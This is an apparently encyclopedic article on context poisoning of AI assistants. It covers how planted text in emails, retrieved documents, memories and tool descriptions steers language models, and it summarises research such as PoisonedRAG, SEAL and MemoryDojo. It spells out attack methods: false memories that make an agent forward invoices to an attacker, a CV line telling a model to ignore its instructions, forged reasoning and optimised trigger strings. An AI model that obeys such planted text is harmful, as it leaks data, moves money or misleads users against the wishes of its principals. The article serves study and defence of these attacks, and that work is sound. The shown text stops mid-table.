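# Context poisoning attacks on AI assistants and cloud-hosted language models in critical settings

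## What a context window holds and what it means to poison it

Context poisoning is an attack on software built around large language models, the programs that generate the text in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker places text where the model will later process it, and that text changes what the model says or does. The text may be in a web page, an email, a company document, or a note that an assistant saved during an earlier conversation. The attacker needs no access to the model and usually none to the victim's computer. The attack matters most where people use such software to answer medical questions, make payments or run computer systems.

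A language model produces an answer using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and its context, which is the instructions, messages and documents that accompany the request. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Providers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest windows now hold millions of tokens. Context poisoning works entirely through the context and doesn't change the weights.

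### The parts of a context

Most customers, meaning the companies or programmers who build applications on a model, use one that runs on its provider's servers. The application sends a request over the internet and gets a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as independent of the others. Both companies also offer to store the conversation so that the application only has to send what is new. (Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request.) Even then, the old messages still go into the model, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token in a chain of responses as input again. A planted sentence therefore goes into the model again on every later turn until something removes it.

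The harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a program the model can invoke, for instance to search the web or send an email. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the harnesses of twelve agents, which are assistants that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The twelve include Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Besides the user's prompt and the built-in instructions, these harnesses load configuration files, saved memories and tool descriptions. They also load facts about the surroundings, such as recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes in code) and the names of the project's folders, which few users would expect the model to process.

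The context also grows while the agent works. Li and colleagues write one round of this as

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$$

where $C_i$ is the context at round $i$, $T_i$ the tools that the model selects on the strength of that context, and $\mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$ the result of running them in the environment $E$. Whatever a web page returns in round three is part of the input from which the model picks its tools in round four.

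Each piece of context has a message role, a label that indicates how much authority the model should give it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages are the output of programs. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and text quoted inside any message have no authority by default. However, an instruction with authority can give them some, as when a user tells the assistant to carry out the steps in a document. OpenAI revised the specification in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention roles.

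Models are trained to follow these ranks. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes rewarding models for obeying the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions, though the *Model Spec* states that production models do not yet fully follow it. The application assigns the role labels, and the model cannot change them. If the application gives a stranger's text the wrong label, even a model that respects roles perfectly will give the text the wrong rank.

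The table shows the usual arrangement, though labels vary by provider. Anthropic's customers put their standing instructions in a system field, while OpenAI reserves the system role for itself.

| Part of the context | Usual role | Who normally writes it | How an outsider's text can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's rules | System (OpenAI) | The provider | Rarely, if the harness keeps roles apart |
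| Application's instructions | Developer (OpenAI), system (Anthropic) | The customer | Through a file that the harness loads at this level |
| Tool descriptions | System or developer | The maker of the tool | A malicious tool from a public registry |
| Request | User | The person using the application | Pasted text, or a link that fills in the prompt |
| Earlier replies | Assistant | The model | A reply that repeated planted text |
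| Tool replies | Tool | Whoever wrote the page, email or file | Directly |
| Retrieved documents | Depends on the harness | Authors of the collection | Any document the attacker can add |
| Recalled memories | Depends on the harness | The assistant, in earlier sessions | A memory saved after contact with planted text |

Control is divided along the same lines. The provider controls the weights and, at OpenAI, the system messages. The customer controls nearly everything else, including the record of the model's replies, because both companies let customers send assistant messages that the model never produced. Outsiders control the content that tools fetch, and sometimes the tools themselves. Li and colleagues accordingly assume two kinds of attacker, one who writes content the agent will process and one who publishes a component the victim installs.

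Hardly anyone sees the full contents of a context window. According to OpenAI, developers may not know that a system message exists, and users may not know about either the system or the developer messages. A user who wonders why an assistant has started to favour a certain supplier sees only a fraction of the text that produced the recommendation.

### Retrieval, long-term memory and compaction

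Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and adds the best matches to the context before the model answers. It gives the model access to material too large for its window or too recent for its training. In the common design, the harness converts the question and every passage in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then copies the few passages closest to the question into the context, regardless of who wrote them. An attacker who can add one document to the collection can therefore write it to resemble the questions people are likely to ask. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers targeting common queries with content that contains either false information or instructions.

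Long-term memory is a store that an assistant writes to in one session and reads from in later ones. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* notes that machine-learning systems do not keep track of past conversations on their own, so a separate module has to do it. According to Microsoft, consumer assistants typically keep preferences about style and format, details of past projects and contacts, and standing rules the user has set. Coding agents often use plain text files instead. Li and colleagues describe a user-level memory file that the harness loads at every launch, regardless of project, and project-level files that it loads only in the relevant folder. Other systems store extracted facts, linked notes or a graph of entities, and search them before each task. The design affects how often a planted memory comes back, because a search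 might miss it, while a file that loads every time needs no search.

Compaction means replacing a long context with a summary written by a model, so that work can continue. Every file an agent opens and every command it runs adds to the history, and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* notes that once a request no longer fits the window, the provider rejects it and the session stalls. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes several ways to avoid this. The provider can write the summary when the customer asks for one or when the conversation reaches a set length, or the customer can run its own summariser. Recent turns can stay word for word while the summary covers the older ones. Compaction may stop an attack if the summary drops the planted text. It may also help the attacker if the summary restates that text in the model's own neutral words, without any sign that it came from a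 stranger's web page. A customer that runs its own summariser then sends the summary back as its own message, so text that entered as a tool reply can return under a more trusted role.

### Definition and boundaries

Context poisoning is placing adversarial text in a model's context, or in a store that feeds it, to change the model's later behaviour. This planted text may be an instruction or a false fact, such as a wrong account number in a supplier's file.

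Two public classifications have a heading for it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry AML.T0080, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers manipulation of the context that an agent's model uses, with the aim of changing the agent's behaviour persistently. The entry has two variants:

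- MITRE's *Memory* (AML.T0080.000) covers text that enters the assistant's long-term memory and so carries over into future sessions. Users manage such memory by ordinary conversation, by asking the assistant to remember something, and an attacker's text can make the same request.
- MITRE's *Thread* (AML.T0080.001) covers text that stays in one conversation and affects the rest of it. A thread can run for a long time and can have several participants. In MITRE's example an agent serves a shared Slack channel, and one person's malicious message alters how it later treats the others.

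MITRE has a separate entry for documents planted where an agent's tools will find them: AML.T0099, the entry on tool data mentioned above. The definition used here covers both because each puts hostile text in the model's context.

The other classification comes from OWASP (2025), a foundation known for its lists of common web software weaknesses. More than a hundred contributors worked on its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in which category ASI06 is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as poisoning that reshapes behaviour long after the first interaction, and distinguish it from ASI01, the hijacking of an agent's goal by hidden prompts. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the category's co-lead describes persistence as the defining problem, because the system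 goes on trusting the attacker's content after the initial contact. The essay lists configuration files and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work) among the places where such content can persist.

Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with context poisoning.

Indirect prompt injection is a way to deliver planted text to the model through content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than through the user's own message. Much context poisoning starts this way, but not all of it does. MITRE mentions an attacker who has stolen a user's access keys and writes directly into the thread, and Microsoft describes people tricked into pasting a prompt that changes their assistant's memory. An injection that makes an assistant misbehave once and then disappears with the session is the shortest-lived form of poisoning, and OWASP would probably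 put it under a different heading.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, which changes the model's weights and affects everyone who uses it. Context poisoning affects only the users whose contexts contain the planted text, and it ends when every copy of that text is deleted. Deleting every copy can be difficult, as the example below will show.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its provider's rules, but in context poisoning the user is normally the victim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats the two as different kinds of risk. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a website is pursuing the wrong goal because a third party misled it, whereas an assistant that helps a user plan a violent act has followed a harmful instruction from someone it was meant to serve. The distinction is slightly less clear in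 shared threads, where one user can attack another.

Finally, a model's own error can stay in its context with no attacker involved. If an assistant invents a delivery date in its second reply, the harness sends that reply back with every later request, and the model may start to treat the date as fact. Some developers also call this context poisoning. The mechanism is much the same, but nobody has chosen the error for its effect or reworded it until it worked.

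### One email, four stages

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoning through agent memory, gives the example of a company that uses an assistant to handle its correspondence and send invoices. An attacker sends the company an email that includes a statement that the user likes outgoing invoices to be forwarded to a certain address, though the user has never said so.

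1. *Entry.* The user asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail. A tool fetches the email, and its text enters the context as a tool reply.
2. *Storage.* When the session ends, the memory system extracts what seems worth keeping. It saves the false preference, perhaps reworded, next to true ones.
3. *Retrieval.* Weeks later the user asks for an invoice to go to a client. The harness searches memory for anything relevant to invoices and adds the preference to the context.
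4. *Effect.* The assistant sends the invoice to the client and forwards a copy to the attacker.

Without memory, the attacker might have obtained only one invoice, but with it the forwarding can continue long after the email is gone. Storing the text as a memory also raises its standing. Li and colleagues describe every source of context by its content, its role and its scope, meaning whether it applies to a single session, a project or everything the user does. The email was a tool reply confined to one session, while the memory looks like the user's own wish and applies to all later sessions. They call such a rise in standing context privilege escalation.

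Each stage after entry can fail, and each has its own rate. The write rate is the share of attempts in which planted text is stored in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks in which stored planted text returns to the context. The activation rate is the share of tasks with planted text in context in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 90%, 50% and 40%. The share of later tasks affected is then

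$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$$

or 18%. In whole numbers, imagine a hundred such attacks, each followed by ten tasks, which makes a thousand tasks. Nine hundred of them come after a successful write. The planted text returns in 450, and the assistant acts on it in 180.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as successful, and the same thousand tasks could yield several different rates. A researcher who puts the planted text directly into the context will report 40%. One who puts it into the memory store by hand, so that the write cannot fail, will report 20%. Yang and colleagues measure retrieval across all later sessions, including those where nothing was stored, so their retrieval rate here would be 45% rather than 50%. Their measure of behaviour across later tasks would give the 18%.

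They also report the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds at least once, and that number can be far higher. If the ten tasks were independent of one another, a stored memory would have a 20% chance of taking effect on each, and the chance of at least one success in a run would be

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.80$$

So "18%" and "80%" can describe the same attack. The larger figure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a single bank statement. Real tasks are not independent, though, so the true figure is below 80%. A preference about invoices will come back nearly every time the user mentions invoices and hardly ever when the user is booking a flight, so the successes cluster together.

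The multiplication also leaves out the fact that planted text can spread to new records. When the assistant forwards an invoice, the memory system may record that the assistant did so for this user, and the new record also contains the attacker's instruction. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and count it separately from the persistence of the original entry. A user who finds and deletes the false preference may leave the copies in place.

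### What makes a setting critical

A setting is critical when a wrong answer or action there can harm patients, lose money, disrupt services or expose secrets. Poisoning works the same way everywhere, but an assistant that leaks 18% of a firm's invoices does much more harm than one that recommends the wrong restaurant in 18% of cases.

The difference depends partly on what the assistant can do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says assistants should take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent with access to a hospital's records or a company's servers can make many such calls. Li and colleagues list denial of service and the running of an attacker's code on the victim's machine among the consequences of the attacks they studied.

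But a poisoned assistant can do harm without any tools, by misleading the person who uses it. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a chief financial officer asks an assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. Weeks earlier, the officer had clicked a button to summarise a blog post, and the button's link contained an instruction for the assistant to remember one supplier as the best. The assistant now recommends that supplier in a detailed and confident analysis, and the company signs a multi-year contract. A person approved the decision, as many safety procedures require, but this did not protect against the planted text because the officer had no reason to suspect it was there.

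## Why planted text changes a model's behaviour

An agent works in a loop. The harness adds the results of each round to the context, and the model picks its next tools on the basis of everything there:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T})$$

Here $M$ is the model, $C_i$ the context in round $i$, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of available tools and $T_i$ the tools the model picks. Planted text affects these choices directly for as long as it stays in the context. It also affects later rounds indirectly. For example, if it leads the agent to open one file rather than another in round 4, the contents of that file influence round 5 and everything after, even if someone deletes the planted text in the meantime.

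One planted item can affect every later step, but how often it does varies a great deal with the model, the wording and the length of the session.

### Commands, false facts and false precedents

Planted text can give the model a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a hypothetical recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

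A planted false fact gives the model a false premise to reason from. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites an experiment on trivia questions in which Kumar and Chopra gave models a note that supported a wrong answer and was presented as coming from a verified source. The note overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models tested.

A false precedent is a fabricated example of past success. It can work because some agents search their memory for similar tasks and imitate what worked. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack called AgentPoison, which stores malicious demonstrations in an agent's memory or knowledge base so that the agent retrieves them when a matching request arrives. In a payments assistant, such a record might show the assistant paying an urgent invoice without a second approval and the manager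 thanking it. The record gives the model a pattern to continue, even though it contains no instruction and no claim about the current invoice.

Real attacks mix false facts with commands. The planted email about forwarding invoices stated a false fact about the user's preferences, and the assistant treated it as a standing instruction. The distinction still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for commands is not designed to catch a wrong account number.

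### The argument that models cannot separate instructions from data

Many security researchers think commands in planted text are a permanent problem for language models. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The whole context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count system instructions, user messages, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning as parts of this single stream.
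2. The model uses every token for the same purpose, which is to predict the next one. It has no separate component that carries out instructions while another merely stores data.
3. Role labels are tokens in the same sequence. They influence the prediction alongside other cues, such as style, position and wording, and an attacker controls many of those.
4. The words of a passage do not settle whether it is an instruction. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the same email is plain data in one context, while in another it amounts to a request to share project details that the system prompt protects.
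5. The model therefore has to infer which text has authority, partly from cues that an attacker can imitate, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

David C compares this with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL may be able to read or change the entire database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because inside them there is "only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind, and worries that developers who think of it as another SQL injection will trust a fix that does not exist.

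The argument shows that separation isn't guaranteed, but not how often it fails. A model could in principle learn to give role labels so much weight that no wording would override them, and most replies to the argument are attempts to achieve this.

One reply is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message roles like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. If the training succeeds, a command in a tool reply loses to the user's request however the attacker words it. The other reply is to change the architecture. In an ordinary model a word has the same embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, whether it came from the user or a stranger's web page. Designs such as *ASIDE* (2025) give instructions and data different representations. The harness applies the mark, so an attacker can't forge it by typing. This comes closer to a parameterised query,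 but both kinds of token still pass through one network, which has to learn what the mark means. (Other designs leave the model alone and stop untrusted text from choosing actions.)

### Tests of separation and of the instruction hierarchy

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the problem a formal definition. Their model $g$ takes an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. They add a probe $x$, a small unrelated task, to one or the other, and define the separation score as

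$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the examples come and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the two sets of outputs differ. A program that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because it would behave identically wherever the probe was.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, so the practical version looks for a telltale word. In one item the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The score is the share of probes that the model leaves alone in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instructions. On 9,160 items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. The researchers then tried to improve matters, with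 these average results for the seven open models:

| Treatment | Separation score | Probes answered when placed in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Better prompt wording | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt tokens found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem on this test but made the models worse at following instructions. GPT-4 avoided this trade-off with a good prompt, which raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and led it to answer more of the legitimate probes. However, GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Even at 95.3%, it would answer roughly 400 probes that it should have ignored.

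These models are now old, and the test was harsh in one respect because it put the data in the user message, and providers train models to respond to users. *ASIDE* scores its architecture on the same items and measures usefulness separately, which is sensible given what happened with fine-tuning.

Newer tests put hostile text where an attacker would, such as in a tool's reply. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. On average, models followed the system's rule over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over conflicting text in a tool reply only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Training models to prioritise higher-ranked instructions evidently helps the best models a lot. However, the conflicts came from fixed templates, and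 an attacker who can keep rewording the planted text should succeed more often.

Laddha and colleagues investigated what decides these conflicts. A system message usually differs from a tool reply in position, role and introductory label, so they varied each of these while keeping the instruction's text the same. In a typical test item, up to five sources each demand a different capitalisation for the same field names. They collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time, but that advantage shrank or reversed when each instruction had its own message.

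The system role gave little protection. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the Qwen models usually followed the later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. But in tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model obeyed the policy less often when it was in the system (or developer) message than when the same words came first as a labelled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points. In the researchers' keyword search, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so a user would seldom find out. The experiments involved no attacker and little was at stake, and they did not include the largest commercial models. They still show that an instruction's position can affect a model's behaviour more than its role does, even when nobody is trying to exploit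 this.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar spread across eight models, some of which favour the system message, some the user, and some neither. It also examines one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user. The model's internal activity indicates in advance which one it will follow, and adjusting this activity made it follow the system message 53% of the time, up from 13%. The adjustment covered only four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style.

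### Confusion about roles

Ye and colleagues tried to find out whether a model identifies text as coming from a tool even when it follows instructions in that text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for five roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only the effect of a label. They then applied it to real conversations whose labels they had removed or replaced with wrong ones.

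Style affected the classifier's output far more than labels did. When the researchers put user-style text inside a tool label, the classifier still assigned a 76–88% probability that it was user text and at most a 20% probability that it was tool text. This held in all four models, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters. Stating in plain words that a passage came from the user had a similar effect.

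To test whether this confusion matters for attacks, they hid one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They made 1,000 attempts using 212 framings of the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity looked least like a response to user text, and 70% of the time when it looked most like one. The relationship also held among framings that all claimed to come from the user, which makes it less likely that more persuasive framings simply raised both the resemblance to user text and the success rate.

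Ye and colleagues also tested forged reasoning, text that imitates the notes a model writes to itself before answering. In a similar file-stealing task, ordinary planted commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on all the models. In a separate test on harmful requests, rewording the forgeries so that they no longer resembled the model's own style, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. The researchers infer that models resist familiar attacks by recognising them, rather than by tracking where text comes from. That would explain why a model can do very well on a standard benchmark and then fail against a new attack. Applying this explanation to the largest commercial models remains an extrapolation, because outsiders can't measure their internal activity.

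### Why perfect separation would not stop false facts

A model with a perfect separation score can still repeat false information planted in its data. If a user asks for a supplier's bank details and an attacker has changed the account number in the supplier's file, the model reports the attacker's number. It has used the data to answer the question, which is the purpose of retrieval, without obeying anything in it. A model whose answers didn't depend on its data would be useless for the job. A false precedent can work in much the same way if the harness retrieves past cases for the model to imitate.

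Some evidence suggests that a model's answers are easier to corrupt than its actions. McCauley and colleagues found that several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than planted instructions to change the language or factual content of a reply. Those instructions were still commands, so better separation of instructions from data would help against them. It would not help against a plain false statement, so the assistant needs another way to judge whether the source is right, such as checking its provenance or consulting a second source.

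### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The attacker may not be authorised to send the company's money anywhere, but the assistant is, so the attacker only has to influence the assistant.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) demonstrates this with third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT and share one conversation. A malicious app adds a note to the conversation saying that hotel searches should use Osaka instead of Tokyo. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, ChatGPT passes Osaka to a legitimate booking app. The booking app has no flaw, and the malicious app never contacts it. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack to the design of the shared context, which holds text from the user, the platform and every app without recording where each piece came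 from.

A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose behalf it is acting on. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no reliable way to make that check. Some harnesses make this harder by giving a stranger's text a more trusted role than it should have. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can do anything its tools can do, and to choose the model's tools accordingly.

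### Planted text that refers to the real conversation

An attacker can also make a command more convincing by surrounding it with true facts. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can read a harmless conversation between a user and an agent, perhaps through a malicious plug-in, but can't alter it. The attacker then places a single message where one of the agent's tools will fetch it. If a transfer failed earlier in the conversation, the message might present a payment to the attacker as the step that completes the transfer. The agent can confirm that the earlier transfer failed, but it can't tell from this whether the user wants the new payment.

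They tested this on two collections of simulated tasks, using short conversations that a language model had written from real and staged customer dialogues. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the rate was 33.8% with Qwen3.5-27B, against 20.3% for the benchmark's own attack. On InjecAgent, which covers direct harm and data theft, it was 87.3% against 40.8%. The abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but the results table lists that figure as the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed under attack. ChatInject, an existing attack that imitates role markers, did almost as well, at 32.3% on AgentDojo and 85.8% on InjecAgent. Success on AgentDojo varied between models, from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

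Much of the improvement seems to come from making the requested action sound urgent or important. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, the basic attack succeeded 24.6% of the time. Adding a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, while using more urgent or important-sounding wording without such a detail raised it to 38.0%. Doing both raised it to 44.6%. Han and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins for these four figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. Using the conversation does appear to help, but an attacker who can't read it loses less than the attack's premise would suggest.

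### How long a poisoned tool description keeps working

Tool descriptions are an attractive place to plant text because they stay in the context throughout a session, which makes them an input to every decision in the loop described at the start of this section. But Zhou and colleagues found that the descriptions' influence can fade quickly.

In one experiment, researchers disguised a malicious tool as a translator and wrote in its description that the agent should call it whenever it came across a certain piece of corrupted text. They then ran a 20-round task many times, inserting the corrupted text in a different round each time. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the tool from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called it when the text appeared in early rounds, but almost never after that.

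The researchers suspected that the model's reasoning was failing to mention the corrupted text as the context grew. To test this, they began the model's reasoning with a short phrase acknowledging the corruption. The attack's success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from zero to around 90% across the rounds, while irrelevant phrases in a similar style had no consistent effect. The instruction had been in the context all along, and the model acted on it once its reasoning mentioned the trigger.

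SEAL is an attack that produces this effect without access to the victim's reasoning. The attacker uses a small open model to search for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reasoning with the desired phrase, and then leaves the string unchanged for the whole session. Zhou and colleagues call an attack $\epsilon$-persistent if, in every round where the trigger condition $\phi$ holds, the agent picks the malicious tool $T_m$ with probability at least $\epsilon$:

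$$\phi(C_t) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P(a_t = T_m \mid C_t) \ge \epsilon$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action in round $t$. They tested seven tasks of six to ten rounds, with the trigger in each of 52 possible positions. Their success rate is the share of those positions at which the agent chose the malicious tool. On Qwen-2.5-7B it was 75% with the string in content that the agent fetched, and 79% with the string in the tool description. The same disguised tool without an optimised string managed about 8%.

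Fading is not universal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain version succeeded at about 73% of positions and SEAL's best version at about 90%. The number of tools also matters. A string that the researchers had optimised with three tools available stopped working altogether when there were 20, although optimising it again for the larger set brought success back to 67% on the one task they tried. Strings built on Qwen-2.5-7B also worked on commercial models, with success rates of 52% on GPT-4o and 71% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the string was in fetched content. Both models are well behind current ones, but Zhou and colleagues report that the attack also transferred to the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

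Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. Measurements showed that plain triggers received little attention from the first round onwards. SEAL's strings received more throughout, but their share also fell as the context grew. This fits the explanation that long contexts dilute planted text, but attention weights alone can't establish the cause. A model can also mention the trigger without taking the action the attacker wanted. In a task that used Google Maps, 78% of the model's replies opened with the attacker's phrase, but only 33% called the malicious tool. In one failed attack, the model mentioned the supposed decoding error and then repeated its search for cafés.

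## Laboratory experiments on document retrieval

Text planted in a document collection can affect a model's answer only if the harness copies it into the model's context. An attacker targeting a RAG system therefore has to get a passage ranked above nearly everything else in the collection and have it change the answer. Experiments since 2024 suggest that both steps are fairly easy when the attacker knows roughly what users will ask.

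### How a planted passage reaches the context

The program that compares the vectors of questions and passages is called a retriever. It computes them with encoders, which are small neural networks, and scores each passage $T$ by its similarity to the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the similarity of the vectors they produce. A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The harness then copies the $k$ highest-scoring passages into the context.

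Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant who approves access to the payroll server. The figures below are invented, and the vectors have two entries instead of the hundreds in real ones. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and $k$ is 2.

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page that repeats the question and names the help desk | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.97 |
| Rule that a server's owner approves access to it | (0.90, 0.40) | 0.96 |
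| Register listing the finance director as owner of the payroll server | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.90 |
| Instructions for ordering a laptop | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.52 |

Before the attack, the model receives the rule and the register, which together give the right answer. The planted page pushes the register into third place and out of the context. The only name left in the context is then the one on the false page, because the rule is general and doesn't name anyone. If $k$ were 3, the context would also include the register, and the model would at least have conflicting evidence.

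A planted document can do harm by crowding out genuine evidence, even if the model doesn't follow any instructions in it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies this displacement separately from its effect on answers.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe what they call the first attack of this kind on RAG. They presented it at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in August 2025. Their attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each, and can add a few passages to the collection but can't read the collection or query the model. Formally, the attacker wants the set of planted passages $\Gamma$ that maximises

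$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = R_i\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of target questions, $\mathcal{D}$ the genuine collection, $\mathcal{E}$ the $k$ passages retrieved for question $Q_i$, and $R_i$ the attacker's answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

Solving this directly is hard, so the researchers split it into two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted passage is among the top $k$ for the target question. The *generation condition* is that a model gives the false answer when it has only that passage as context. Each planted passage has a part for each condition:

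1. A language model writes about 30 words in support of the false answer. The attacker checks that a model given only these words repeats the answer, and otherwise tries again. This took between one and three attempts on average.
2. An attacker with no access to the retriever puts the target question in front of those words. No text is more similar to a question than the question itself.
3. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters starts from the question and swaps words automatically to raise the similarity score further. This takes under 30 seconds per passage, and the result often begins with gibberish.

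The experiments used three public question sets, each with its own collection of passages: Natural Questions (2.7 million), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, planted five passages per question and retrieved the top five. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the reply contained the attacker's answer. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the rates for the three sets, in the same order, were 97%, 99% and 91% on Google's PaLM 2, and 97%, 93% and 92% on GPT-4. Rates were similar on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The size of the collection hardly matters because a planted passage only has to rank above the few genuine passages closest to the question.

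Access to the retriever did not help attackers much. With PaLM 2, their success rate was the same as without access on Natural Questions and slightly lower on the other two datasets, possibly because the word swaps garbled the meaning. Measuring success by searching replies for the attacker's answer overstates some results. When people checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the measured success rate fell from 97% to 92%. In one reply that the search had counted as a success, the model said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct one.

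Zou and colleagues also tested the question and the false text separately. The question alone reached the context almost every time but produced the false answer for only 3% of Natural Questions targets. The false text alone filled about half of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. A command to give the false answer, with the question included to help retrieval, filled nearly three quarters of those places but succeeded only 62% of the time. On HotpotQA, almost all the planted passages reached the context in either form. The command succeeded 93% of the time there and the false statement 99%, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer has little need for commands.

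### Competition from genuine passages

The headline rates come from a setting that favours the attacker. With five planted passages and five places in the context, the model usually receives nothing but planted text. In another experiment Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five, using the version without access to the retriever:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
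|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
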